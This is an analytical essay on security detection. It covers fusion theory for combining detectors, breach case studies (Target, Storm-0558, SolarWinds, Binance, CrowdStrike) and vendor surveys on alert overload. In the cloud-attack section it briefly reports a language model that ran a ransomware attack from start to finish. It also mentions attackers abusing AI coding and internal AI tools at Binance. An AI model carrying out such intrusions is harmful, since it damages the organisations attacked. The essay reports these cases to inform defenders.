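Engineers faced this problem long before companies had security operations centers. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) traces the field to military planners' need to combine distant radars and sonars that couldn't transmit everything they received. In the usual model, several sensors each observe something and send a short message to a fusion center, without communicating with one another. The fusion center, the theory's name for a joining layer, makes a decision based on the messages.

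In 1981, Tenney and Sandell solved the basic case of two sensors that each send a one-bit message. Tsitsiklis explains in his review *Decentralized Detection* that they showed each sensor can do its best by comparing its own likelihood ratio with a threshold, provided the observations are independent given the truth. But each sensor's best threshold depends on the other's, so a vendor who tunes a login monitor without considering the customer's storage monitor is solving a different problem from the customer's. In one of Tenney and Sandell's examples, two identical sensors should use different thresholds, because the penalty for both being wrong at once is so high that one should raise alarms easily and the other only on stronger evidence. Tsitsiklis adds that identical thresholds usually perform almost as well when the goal is to make as few errors as possible.

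Chair and Varshney asked in 1986 how a center should combine decisions from sensors that someone else has already tuned, which is closer to a SOC's position. Their rule is a weighted vote in which each alert adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a score and each silent detector lowers the score. The center raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold that reflects the base rate and the harm from each kind of error. In base-10 logarithms, an alert from one of the three detectors above adds 1.95 points and a silence subtracts 1.0, and an attack is more likely than not once the total exceeds 4. Three alerts total 5.9. Two alerts and a silence total 2.9, so an analyst willing to check a dozen harmless cases for each real one would set the threshold there. A detector with a tenth of the false positives would add 2.95 points per alert.

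This rule doesn't require general intelligence. Tsitsiklis points out that engineers can compute the center's whole decision in advance as a table. With three detectors that either fire or stay silent, the table has eight rows. Computing it does require knowing each detector's error rates.

The fusion center loses some accuracy compared with a system that collects everything, because it has only part of the information. Viswanathan and Varshney note that good processing at the sensors can make this loss small. Tsitsiklis reports numerical experiments in which sensors with only four or five possible messages sometimes came very close to full sharing. A detector that sends a five-level suspicion score for every event, including events it would never raise an alert about, may therefore be nearly as useful as one that sends its entire log. But these results assume independence given the truth,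 and the coins are not independent in that way.

Without that assumption, the theory gets much harder. Tsitsiklis gives a small example in which two sensors always receive the same number from 1 to 4 and may each send one bit. If one reports whether the number is in {1, 2} and the other whether it is in {1, 3}, the center can work out the number exactly. It can't if both sensors only report whether the number is above a threshold. The report about {1, 3} would be useless as a verdict on whether the number is suspiciously high, but it is the right one to send. Detectors that vendors build to raise meaningful alerts by themselves will not send messages like that.

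Finding the best messages is also computationally hard. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, considered two sensors that each send one bit to a center. If each sensor can receive 50 different readings and the two sensors' readings are independent given the truth, a designer has 51 candidate rules per sensor and 2,601 pairs to compare. Without independence, there may be as many as 2^100 pairs. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method for solving it stays fast as the problem grows. This is true even when one processor with both readings would never make a mistake.

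That last detail matters for the argument about general AI because the difficulty comes from keeping the readings apart. A cleverer designer would still face it, but putting the readings in one place removes it. Tsitsiklis and Athans suggest allowing more communication than is strictly necessary, since this can save a great deal of computation beforehand. They also caution that NP-completeness describes the worst case, and that typical cases may be easier. The result applies to designing the rules, and running good rules is trivial once someone has found them.

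### Diversity, and an attacker who picks the path

The hope that some detectors will catch attacks that others miss also depends on independence. So do the estimate that each extra layer of defense stops nine in ten of the remaining attackers and the figure in the table above that three detectors together miss only one attack in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied lessons from research on software reliability to this question. Engineers had hoped that programs written by independent teams would fail independently, but in experiments the failures were strongly correlated. Using several versions still helped, though much less than independence would have predicted.

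Some security engineers object that probability has no place here because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the defender is uncertain about when and how the next attack will come, whatever the attacker intends, and that probability describes that uncertainty. Their central equation gives the chance that two detectors, A and B, both miss an attack:

P(both miss) = *Q*A × *Q*B + covariance

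Here *Q*A and *Q*B are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive when attacks that tend to get past A also tend to get past B, zero when there is no such connection, and negative when attacks that tend to get past one detector tend to be caught by the other.

Suppose half of all attacks use malware and half use stolen passwords. Detectors A and B each miss 1% of the malware attacks and 19% of the password attacks, an average of 10%. Detector C misses 21% of the malware attacks and 1% of the password attacks, an average of 11%. Within each type of attack, the detectors' misses are independent.

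| Pair of detectors | Both miss, equal mix | Both miss, malware only | Both miss, stolen passwords only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.8% | 0.01% | 3.6% |
| A and C | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A buyer who ranked products by average score would choose A and B, a pair that misses nine times as many attacks as A and C. Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that the two best detectors are not always the best pair. They therefore want testers to report results for each category of attack instead of one average.

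The last column shows the more serious problem. The equation averages over a mix of attacks, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers control that mix. An attacker who learns that A and B are both weak against stolen passwords will use only stolen passwords, which doubles the pair's miss rate even though neither product has changed. Against A and C, an attacker gains almost nothing by switching attacks. Littlewood and Strigini call this kind of pairing tailored diversity, in which each layer is strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others.

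Even A and C may share a weakness that nobody listed. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the internet's 13 root name servers. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each, compromising all 13 takes 13 times the effort of compromising one. But if they all contain the same defect, an attacker who has exploited it on one server can compromise the other 12 with almost no extra effort. The stolen password in the running example acts as such a shared defect.

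The best fusion rule also depends on which detectors the attacker can avoid. The "all three" rule did very well in the first table, but it fails against an intruder who can reliably avoid the login monitor, for instance by working from the employee's own laptop, however good the other two detectors are. The "at least two" rule would still catch about eight in ten of these attacks, with 30 false alerts a day. If the intruder can avoid two detectors, only the "any" rule can still catch the attack, and it brings back the queue of nearly 3,000 alerts.

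People disagree about whether more layers are always worth having. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that a capable adversary can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each, so one very strong layer may protect better than several mediocre ones. More components also interact in more ways, which gives an attacker more to exploit. A commenter replied that safety engineers add barriers because none is perfect, and never treat the extra barriers as a reason to make each one weaker. OscarD answered that limited budgets force a choice between more layers and stronger ones. The choice is a little different for detectors, because a company usually owns the separate layers already and much of the remaining cost is in connecting them.

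### Counting the links

If every detector exchanges data directly with every other, *n* detectors need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, but they need only *n* if each sends its data to a shared store. The numbers are equal for three detectors. Ten detectors need 45 direct links or 10 links to a shared store, and fifty need 1,225 or 50. Adding a fifty-first detector takes fifty new links in the pairwise arrangement and one with a shared store. Each link also has to reconcile names, clocks and formats, so an interpretation gap can open at any of them.

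A chain, in which each detector passes its verdict to the next, needs only *n* − 1 links. According to Viswanathan and Varshney, the best chain of two sensors does at least as well as the best pair with a separate fusion center. With many sensors, though, the miss rate falls much more slowly in a chain than it would with a fusion center, delays add up, and a break in the middle does serious damage. An intruder who gets into the shared store can tamper with the evidence from every domain at once.

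Pairwise links also miss some patterns. In a three-detector version of the coin example, the readings during an attack always contain an even number of heads. Any two detectors still look like unrelated fair coins, so linking them reveals nothing, but a program with all three series finds the pattern as easily as before. A shared store makes such a test possible but doesn't determine which test to run.

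Ten detectors form 1,013 groups of two or more. If a program ran a test like the coin test on every group, and each test wrongly flagged one in 1,024 harmless events, the program would raise about one false alert per harmless event. Using longer series of readings can lower that rate, but it would delay the warning. Alternatively, the program could test only the groups that somebody has reason to suspect.

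Detection theory's models assume that the designer knows how the readings behave together, both in normal use and in an attack. When that is true, the joining layer can be a table or a weighted sum. When an intruder does something new, the designer doesn't know how the readings behave in the attack, and someone or something has to guess which records belong together. The theory can determine which records must be available for the guess to succeed, but it treats an analyst, a language model and an exhaustive search the same way, so it offers little help in choosing among them.

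## What incident investigations show

Detection theory doesn't establish how often intruders use attacks that no detector can catch on its own. After a breach, investigators can at least use the records to establish what each tool detected and when. Such attacks hardly appear in the best-documented cases. Usually a single tool or log held a fairly clear sign of the intrusion, but the defenders either didn't collect that log or didn't act on the sign in time.

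### Target: two tools flagged one server

The Target breach of 2013, in which security staff ignored an escalated malware alarm, is the standard example of a response gap. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) also reports that two products had flagged the same server, which matters for joining tools. The intruders got in on 12 November with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor that had access to Target's network for billing. By the end of the month, they had put a program that copies card numbers on most of Target's checkout terminals. Around 28 November, Symantec's antivirus software detected malicious behavior on an internal server. On 30 November, FireEye's malware detector raised an urgent alert about the same server, where the intruders had installed software for sending the stolen data out. It raised more alerts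 when they installed new versions on 2 and 3 December.

The thieves began moving data out of Target's network on 2 December, two days after FireEye's first alert, and continued for about two weeks. FireEye's software had decoded the addresses of the outside servers that would receive the data. Target's executives testified that the Department of Justice told them of the breach on 12 December. The thieves got 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

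A program that counted alerts per machine would have made the server stand out. At the accuracy and base rate in the earlier worked example, about 45% of the events that two independent detectors both flag are real attacks, compared with less than 1% of those that only one flags. A better ranking might have helped, because FireEye's alert had only the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought that analysts may have taken it for a false positive if the system alarmed often. But analysts in Bangalore had already picked out this alert and passed it on, so a better ranking might not have changed what happened in Minneapolis. Letting FireEye delete the malware automatically would have worked without any joining layer.

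The Senate staff worked from press reports and outside experts' analyses, before Target had finished its forensic examination. They couldn't establish how the intruders got from the billing system to the checkout terminals. Experts disagreed about the malware. One called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while another called it "incredibly sophisticated".

### Microsoft's cloud email: one log and one rule

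In May and June 2023, a group linked to China and tracked by Microsoft as Storm-0558 read mailboxes belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew (2024). CIO Dive reports that the group took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, a secret code that marks login passes as genuine, and used it to forge passes. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw, Microsoft's email service for organizations accepted it too. This was an interpretation gap inside one company, since two of its systems treated the same key as valid for different purposes.

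The intruders had forged passes, so they didn't need to send a deceptive email, guess a password or put malware on anyone's laptop, and most detectors had nothing to report. ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* recounts that the State Department detected the suspicious activity on 15 June. Microsoft says it identified the campaign the next day. The department had paid for a more expensive license that included a log of every time a program opened a mail item. Its analysts had written a rule for that log, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which raised an alert when an unfamiliar program read someone's mail.

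Customers with cheaper licenses did not have this log. That was a coverage gap, and a joining layer would have had nothing to join. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI said at the time that they knew of no other log that would have revealed the theft. Microsoft then agreed to give more customers access to detailed logs. The rule that caught the intruders was narrow, checking one log for one condition, but it took an analyst who understood email systems to think of it.

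The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government set up to study major incidents, attributed the intrusion to failures that came before detection. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes its finding that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The Board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and the company's inadequate security culture. It also criticized Microsoft for relying on a customer to notice that the key had been compromised.

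### Attacks on cloud accounts

An attack on a Microsoft Azure customer in early June 2026 was much faster. Microsoft attributes it to a group it calls Storm-3168, also known as JADEPUFFER. Microsoft's analysis, *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026), describes the use of compromised service principals, which are accounts that programs use to log in. *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the sequence. Over nearly 16 hours, one account made more than 300 requests to list the victim's machines and other resources. A second account then carried out more than 150 operations in 35 minutes to destroy resources or collect credentials. The destruction itself took about seven minutes and included more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, most of which succeeded. Every attempt to delete a database failed because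 the requests used an unsupported version of Azure's interface.

Both accounts acted through Azure's management system, so a good cloud detector could in principle have caught the attack without help from other tools. The quiet phase would have been harder to detect, because cloud customers often log changes but not reads, and a customer who did so would have had no record of most of those 16 hours. The deletions ran at about 14 a minute, so a rule that alerts when more than five storage accounts are deleted in a minute would have triggered within the first half minute.

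But the rule would have needed the authority to freeze the account, because an analyst might take most of the seven minutes to open and read the alert. So this was mainly a response gap, and a better-informed joining layer that only advised people would probably have been too late. LaPorte (2026), in *Your Cloud Permissions Worked Exactly as Designed. That Was the Problem*, argues that restricting an account's permissions limits what an intruder can reach, but only independent safeguards can stop the intruder from destroying what is within reach. The attackers also targeted the locks that protect the victim's backups from deletion, and a lock that the compromised account can remove isn't independent in LaPorte's sense.

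The group is also evidence that an AI attacker can combine steps. Sysdig, a cloud security company, had earlier documented what it described as the first ransomware operation that a large language model ran from start to finish. The model broke in through a known software flaw, collected passwords, moved to other systems and destroyed a database. Sysdig wrote that none of the techniques was new or sophisticated, but that it was notable that a model had combined them to attack neglected systems. That supports the prediction by Zhuo and colleagues that AI will make ordinary attacks cheap. It is weaker evidence that defenders need a general AI, since patching the known flaw would have prevented the break-in.

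A different intrusion, which Microsoft (2026) attributes to a group called Storm-2949, did cross security domains, and the victim had a tool that joined alerts across them. The intruders probably posed as IT support staff and persuaded employees to approve login prompts, which let them reset passwords and lock out the account owners. They downloaded thousands of files from cloud storage in a single action, took passwords from a digital vault within four minutes, and moved on to databases and virtual machines, where they tried to turn off the antivirus software. Microsoft says its Defender product linked alerts from endpoints and the cloud into unified incidents, which helped analysts piece the activity together.

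Even so, the theft from cloud storage continued over several days. Either the linked alerts came late or people acted on them slowly, and each problem needs a different fix. The case shows that a fixed commercial product can connect signals across domains, but not that doing so helped the victim much. Microsoft, which sells the product, wrote the account.

Simple coverage gaps still occur. In a ransomware case that Microsoft (2025) attributes to another group, Storm-0501, the attackers reached the victim's cloud through a server that its endpoint tool didn't cover. A joining layer can't use records from a machine that sends none, although it might detect that they are missing.

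### Binance: several warnings in five months

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* summarize the company's initial findings.

| Date | What the attackers did | What the defenders had |
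|---|---|---|
| June | Got an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallet software to install a tampered AI coding tool | The security team found it, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team |
| September | Got a second engineer to run malicious code as an assignment in a fake job interview | The endpoint tools didn't detect the malware |
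| 20 October | Used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet developers | No publicly known alert |
| 29 October | Used one developer's credentials on the other developer's computer and began to move funds | An internal alert about large transfers |

The September failure was a flaw within one tool's domain, since the malware ran on a computer that the endpoint tools were monitoring. The October events look more like a correlation gap. On 29 October, someone used one developer's credentials from another developer's computer. A program could detect this with only a login record and a table of who owns which computer. A rule that flags such logins would raise false alerts in a large company, where colleagues borrow machines, but few engineers at Binance have direct access to the wallets, so there would be few alerts to review for that group.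 It isn't public whether Binance had the two records in one place.

Binance detected the theft once the money began to move, but was slow to stop it. The first transfers emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes. An alert about large transfers led to an investigation, but staff had to devise procedures for revoking access during the theft, and the attackers were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first transfer. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion of the total. At this stage, a prepared procedure for cutting off access would probably have saved more than a better way of interpreting alerts.

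In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI tool. The rest, he says, was a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". His company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his main advice, to run untrusted code only on a disposable virtual machine, doesn't depend on detection. He also points out that an employee who suspects something went wrong in a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to the job search. No detector records that suspicion, so a layer that joins security tools can't use it unless the employee reports it.

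If Segal is right, the Binance case suggests that an internal AI tool with wide access can become a path between domains, but it is poor evidence that a general AI attacker has arrived. How much the tool contributed remains unclear. *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Binance has since hired three outside firms, including Google's Mandiant, to review its security.

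### When the connecting software fails

Software that connects many systems is also a single point from which an intruder or a mistake can affect all of them. In 2020, hackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers hid code in updates to Orion, a network monitoring program from the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the altered updates, which carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. The hackers then selected a much smaller number for further attack, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Orion monitors whether machines are working properly, so it isn't strictly a tool for combining security alerts, but it had similar access to the whole network and often held the passwords.

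Customers' detection tools were unlikely to flag a signed update from a trusted supplier. The code hidden in the update stayed inactive for up to two weeks and disguised its messages as Orion's own traffic. SolarWinds had also advised customers to exempt some of Orion's folders from antivirus scanning, which left a coverage gap around a program with wide access.

FireEye, whose detector had flagged the server at Target, uncovered the campaign in late 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. Its security staff noticed that an employee's account had a second phone newly registered for approving logins. They called the employee, who hadn't registered it, and the resulting investigation led back to Orion. The decisive evidence was one odd login record and a fact that only the employee knew. A language model could have asked the employee about the phone, and so could a fixed program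 that asks for confirmation whenever someone adds one.

In another recent campaign, the attackers also went through a supplier already connected to many organizations. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (October 2026) describes how Storm-0940, a state-backed group, used an AI agent system to speed up a compromise involving ConnectWise, which makes software that IT firms use to manage their clients' computers. The compromise led to the abuse of application credentials across Microsoft 365 customers' systems.

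The largest failure of a security product so far involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its endpoint detector a faulty update describing a new kind of suspicious behavior. The update made the detector look for a 21st piece of data when only 20 existed. Because the detector ran in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows machines had stopped, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The failure disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks, among others. Microsoft put the total at less than 1% of all Windows machines, so the wide disruption suggests that large organizations relied heavily on one supplier.

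### Consolidation or diversity

These failures count against the usual advice to replace many tools with one platform. A single platform has fewer links to maintain and gives analysts records in one format, which narrows interpretation and correlation gaps, but it also gives every machine the same defects. Whether diversity helps depends on how a company arranges it. Suppose that suppliers fail independently, and that each year every supplier has a 1% chance of sending out a faulty update that stops all machines running its product and a separate 1% chance of sending out one that lets an intruder in.

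| Yearly risk | One product on every machine | Two products, each on half the machines | Both products on every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update stops at least some machines | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty updates stop all the machines | 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| An intruder gets in through an update | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Splitting the machines between two suppliers makes a total outage 100 times less likely, which helps a hospital that can keep working with half its computers. But it doubles the chance that an intruder gets in through a supplier, and an intruder who can spread needs only one machine. Running both products on every machine gives defenders two chances to detect an attack, the kind of diversity Littlewood and Strigini study, but it doubles all three risks. The July 2024 outage therefore supports dividing machines between suppliers, while the SolarWinds compromise partly supports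 using fewer suppliers and checking them more carefully.

Defenders of consolidation reply that staged updates and limited privileges remove much of the danger. If a supplier sends each update to 1% of machines and waits an hour, a fault like CrowdStrike's stops about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for this kind of update and gave customers more control over when they receive them. The reply is convincing for faults that appear immediately but weaker for deliberate sabotage, because SolarWinds' altered updates went unnoticed for months and would have passed any test that lasted an hour or a week. Staging also delays protection, since security updates often describe new attacks and the last machines updated stay exposed for longer.

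Limiting privileges would have helped more in the SolarWinds case. A monitoring program that can read records but can't log in elsewhere or change anything is much less useful to an intruder, although it still reveals a great deal about the network. But stopping the Azure attack required the power to freeze an account within minutes, and a joining layer with that power can do damage if someone hijacks it. A compromise is to grant the program a few narrow powers, such as suspending one account for an hour, and require a person's approval once it has suspended a set number of accounts. A hijacked program could then lock out a handful of employees but not delete the company's data. These limits work equally well for a fixed program and an AI model, but they matter more for a model if an intruder can influence the text it reads.

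### Missing cases and hindsight

Published investigations are a biased sample of attacks. Binance says it stopped 57 other attempts by North Korean groups in 2026, but outsiders know little about how. If one detector stopped most of them at the first step, then narrow tools were enough against most of the attempts, and the October theft is a well-known exception.

The bias also affects how often attacks seem to cross domains. Suppose 100 intruders start with a deceptive email. The email filter stops 90, the endpoint detector stops another 8, and the remaining 2 reach the cloud and steal data. Every published breach report will describe an intruder who passed through three domains, even though 98 of the 100 attacks ended in the first two. Someone who read only these reports would conclude that nearly all attacks cross domains and that separate detectors seldom work.

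But investigations cover only intrusions that someone found. If an attack leaves no sign in any single domain, as in the theory's coin-toss example, the victim may never learn of it and no investigator will write it up. FireEye found the SolarWinds intruders after they had spent months inside other organizations. The scarcity of pure correlation gaps in the cases above may therefore mean either that such attacks are rare or that they go undetected.

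Who writes the report also matters. Most of what is publicly known about the cloud intrusions comes from Microsoft, which sells the products it recommends at the end of its reports. Binance investigated itself. The Cyber Safety Review Board was more independent and could criticize a supplier by name, but the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

Even an independent investigator knows the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. The Senate staff analyzed Target's breach using Lockheed Martin's "kill chain", which divides an intrusion into seven steps and holds that defenders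 can stop it by blocking any one of them. Laid out this way, the breach seems to have been preventable at every step. The staff suggested, for example, checking whether the contractor's credentials were turning up in unrelated parts of the network, but conceded that the intruders had probably stopped using them by then.

An investigator works backwards from the stolen data, so each weak sign along the way looks like a warning. Analysts at the time had the same signs mixed in with all the others, most of which led nowhere. To judge whether they should have acted, we would need to know how many other servers at Target set off both Symantec and FireEye that autumn and turned out to be harmless. If there were none, ignoring the pair was a serious mistake, but if there were 500, a rule that counted alerts would have added 500 false alarms to the queue. The Senate staff didn't even know how often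 FireEye's system raised false alarms.

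## What surveys and measurements inside security teams show

The Senate staff couldn't judge Target's analysts fairly because they didn't know how many false alarms surrounded the real one. Security staff have described their everyday false alarms in surveys, and a few researchers have gained access to a team's records and counted the alerts. The surveys cover more organizations and people quote them more often, but the counts are better evidence.

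### What security staff report

In February 2026 Microsoft published figures from a survey it had commissioned from the research firm Omdia. Omdia questioned 300 people responsible for security operations at organizations with more than 750 employees in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Analysts at these organizations used 10.9 consoles on average, and only about 59% of their tools sent data to the SIEM. Two-thirds of the teams spent a fifth of their week collecting and correlating data. An estimated 46% of alerts were false positives, and 42% went uninvestigated.

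Vectra AI, which sells AI-based network detection, surveyed 1,450 security practitioners and managers for its February report (Vectra AI, 2026). According to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*, 69% of them used more than ten detection and response tools, and 39% used more than twenty. These shares were 73% and 45% in an earlier Vectra AI survey, according to BetaNews' *Too many alerts lead security pros to worry they'll miss an attack*, so tool sprawl may have eased a little. The average number of alerts fell from 3,832 a day in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, but 63% of alerts still got no attention.

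In August, Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reported on a smaller survey of 250 professionals, which Prophet Security commissioned. Respondents left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% said an uninvestigated alert had later turned into a serious incident. Two in five had disabled a detection rule, or considered it, because they couldn't keep up with its alerts. In a survey of 1,150 security leaders for Illumio, a network security company, 92% reported incidents they could trace to missed or uninvestigated alerts. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* adds that 44% said this happened only rarely.

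The SANS Institute, a security training company, has surveyed SOCs every year for a decade. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports separately on answers from 444 practitioners and 69 senior executives. Asked for the single biggest barrier to making full use of their SOC, 24% of the executives chose a lack of visibility across the whole enterprise. Practitioners most often chose a lack of skilled staff, but only 14% did so. Crowley thinks that practitioners who complain of uncorrelated alerts and unintegrated tools are describing the same visibility problem as the executives. In its press release, the SANS Institute (2026) goes further and concludes that most organizations already have the tools but lack the integration that would make them useful together.

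Poor visibility can also mean that no tool covers an area. Only 45% of the practitioners said that their SOC monitored even some of the organization's industrial equipment and smart devices. For the other 55%, connecting the existing tools would not reveal an intruder on those devices. The same survey found that 77% of SOCs respond to problems that ordinary users report, nearly as many as respond to automatic SIEM alerts (78%). Users are therefore an important source of detection that vendors' counts of tools leave out.

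Collecting all the data in one place isn't enough either. In the SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, 42% of SOCs put all their incoming data into a SIEM, often without a plan for retrieving or managing it. In the 2026 edition, SOCs that do this gave their technology an average satisfaction grade of 2.76, compared with 2.14 in less capable SOCs. But the 2026 edition also gives the same two grades for SOCs with skilled staff and less capable ones, so it's unclear whether the higher satisfaction goes with the pooled data, the skilled staff or both.

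### IBM's comparison of consolidated and unconsolidated firms

The survey that comes closest to testing consolidation is *Capturing the cybersecurity dividend*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value in January 2025. IBM produced it with Palo Alto Networks, a large seller of security platforms. The researchers surveyed 1,000 executives in 18 countries between July and September 2024 (IBM, 2025). Their organizations had an average of 83 security products from 29 vendors. Firms that had consolidated their tools on a platform took 72 fewer days to detect an incident and 84 fewer days to contain it than those that hadn't.

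To sort the firms, IBM built an index from four questions that executives answered about their own organizations:

- how large a role consolidation plays in the security strategy
- how consolidated the tools are
- how well and how regularly the firm removes outdated products
- how far it has adopted platforms

The index averages the four answers. No outsider counted the tools, and a firm can raise its score on the first question by having a strategy it hasn't yet carried out. The executives also reported the results, so an executive who is generally pleased with the security department may give high marks on both the index questions and the results. This seems likely because some of the gaps are so wide. For example, 96% of executives who had adopted platforms called security a source of value, compared with 8% of those who hadn't.

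Even if the answers were accurate, the comparison wouldn't show that consolidation speeds up detection. Suppose there are 100 well-run firms that detect incidents in 100 days and 100 badly run firms that take 200, whatever tools they have. If 80 of the well-run firms and 20 of the badly run ones consolidate, the consolidated firms will average 120 days and the others 180. The survey would then find a 60-day advantage for consolidation even though it had no effect. Crowley's finding that capable teams decide what they need before they buy makes this explanation plausible, because such teams would probably own fewer redundant products and also catch intruders sooner.

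IBM calls the relationship a correlation when explaining its method, but writes in the same report that "effective security requires platformization". Companies could test that claim by recording detection times before and after merging tools, and comparing them with those of similar firms that changed nothing over the same period.

### Why the survey figures disagree

| Survey | Respondents | Prominent finding | What the sponsor or publisher sells |
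|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 300 | 42% of alerts go uninvestigated | A platform that combines SIEM, identity and endpoint tools |
| Vectra AI | 1,450 | 63% of alerts get no attention | AI-based network detection |
| Prophet Security, in Expert Insights | 250 | 28% of alerts go uninvestigated | AI that investigates alerts |
| Illumio, in Security Boulevard | 1,150 | 92% have had incidents linked to missed alerts | A network security platform |
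| IBM | 1,000 | Consolidated firms detect incidents 72 days sooner | Consulting, in partnership with a platform seller |
| Crowley, for SANS | 444 | Lack of skilled staff is the top challenge | Training |

In every row, the finding is a reason to buy what the company sells. The findings may still be true, and a firm may well have started selling platforms because it believed in consolidation. But the sponsor chooses the questions and which answers to publicize. Even data from the SANS survey, which doesn't promote any single product, end up in sales material. Swimlane's *2026 SANS Security Operations Center (SOC) Survey* (2026) presents them as evidence of gaps that AI-powered automation, which Swimlane sells, is designed to close. Techzine reports that 59% of Vectra AI's own respondents thought vendors flooded them with meaningless alerts to avoid responsibility for breaches.

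Estimates of the share of alerts that go uninvestigated range from 28% to 63%, partly because "uninvestigated" has no fixed meaning. If a program blocks an address and closes the alert, one respondent may count the alert as dealt with, while another may count it as uninvestigated because no analyst saw it. Tool counts differ for a similar reason. IBM's 83 products cover all of security, while Vectra AI asked only about detection and response.

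Some of the reported averages are also doubtful. Respondents to Prophet Security's survey said an investigation takes 75 minutes on average, and over a quarter of their organizations receive more than 500 alerts a day. Investigating 72% of 500 alerts at that rate would take 450 hours a day, or 56 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Few companies have that many analysts, so many of the "investigated" alerts must get only a quick look or an automatic check.

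The surveys also ask some things that respondents can't know. To estimate that 46% of alerts are false positives, a manager has to judge the alerts that nobody opened. The surveys are more reliable on what staff see every day, such as how many consoles they use and whether they have switched off a rule.

### Counting the alerts at one research center

The most detailed public count is by Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024). They worked with the nine-person SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, whose computers are used by researchers around the world. The SOC shared 115.6 million alerts that its rules had raised from network monitoring between April 2018 and July 2022, along with its forensic reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002.

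The alerts averaged about 134,000 a day until August 2020 and just under 25,000 a day from December 2020. By then the team had refined its rules and installed a router that automatically blocks addresses behind certain alerts. The router handled 45% of the later alerts, which still left nearly 14,000 a day, or about 1,500 for each team member.

Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts from the later period by cause.

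| Cause | Alerts, December 2020 to July 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attempted attacks that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Correct matches on legitimate activity (benign triggers) | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 0.01% is a share of alerts, so it describes what is left after the detection rules have filtered the traffic. It is about a hundred times lower than the 0.9% precision in the earlier worked example, in which attacks made up 0.01% of the events before any filtering. It also comes from only three attacks, one of which set off 1,101 of the 1,114 attack alerts, while the other two set off 13 in 20 months. If the attacker behind those 1,101 alerts had been a little more careful, the share would have been closer to one in a million.

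That attack took place in November 2021. The intruder found a database account with no password, got in at 3:42 a.m. and downloaded three files two minutes later. The break-in raised no alert. The first alert came when the intruder used the server to scan 250 outside computers within five seconds. An analyst cut the server off at 7:11, after nearly three and a half hours of alerts. A typical machine on the network set off 0.14 alerts in four hours, and this one set off 1,100, so a program that counted alerts per machine could have woken somebody long before 7:11 without data from any other tool.

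The delay fits a wider pattern in the 227 attack reports. Where the reports gave times, more attacks began outside the SOC's working hours than within them, but analysts discovered most of them during working hours, especially between eight and ten in the morning. About two-thirds were discovered on the day they began. Investigating them took much longer, an average of 53 days for the 28 investigations with recorded dates.

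One cause of slow investigations is the SOC's effort to reduce alert fatigue. When an outsider scans 200 machines, the monitor raises one summary alert instead of 200, and the summary doesn't list the machines. As a result, only 52% of the later alerts identified a victim. Yang and colleagues recovered the missing victims by searching the full connection logs, which raised the number of known victim addresses from about 18,000 to 69,000. The SOC can keep those logs for only two years because they take up so much space. A joining layer that matches alerts by machine would miss the summaries, so the SOC created an interpretation gap by shortening the queue.

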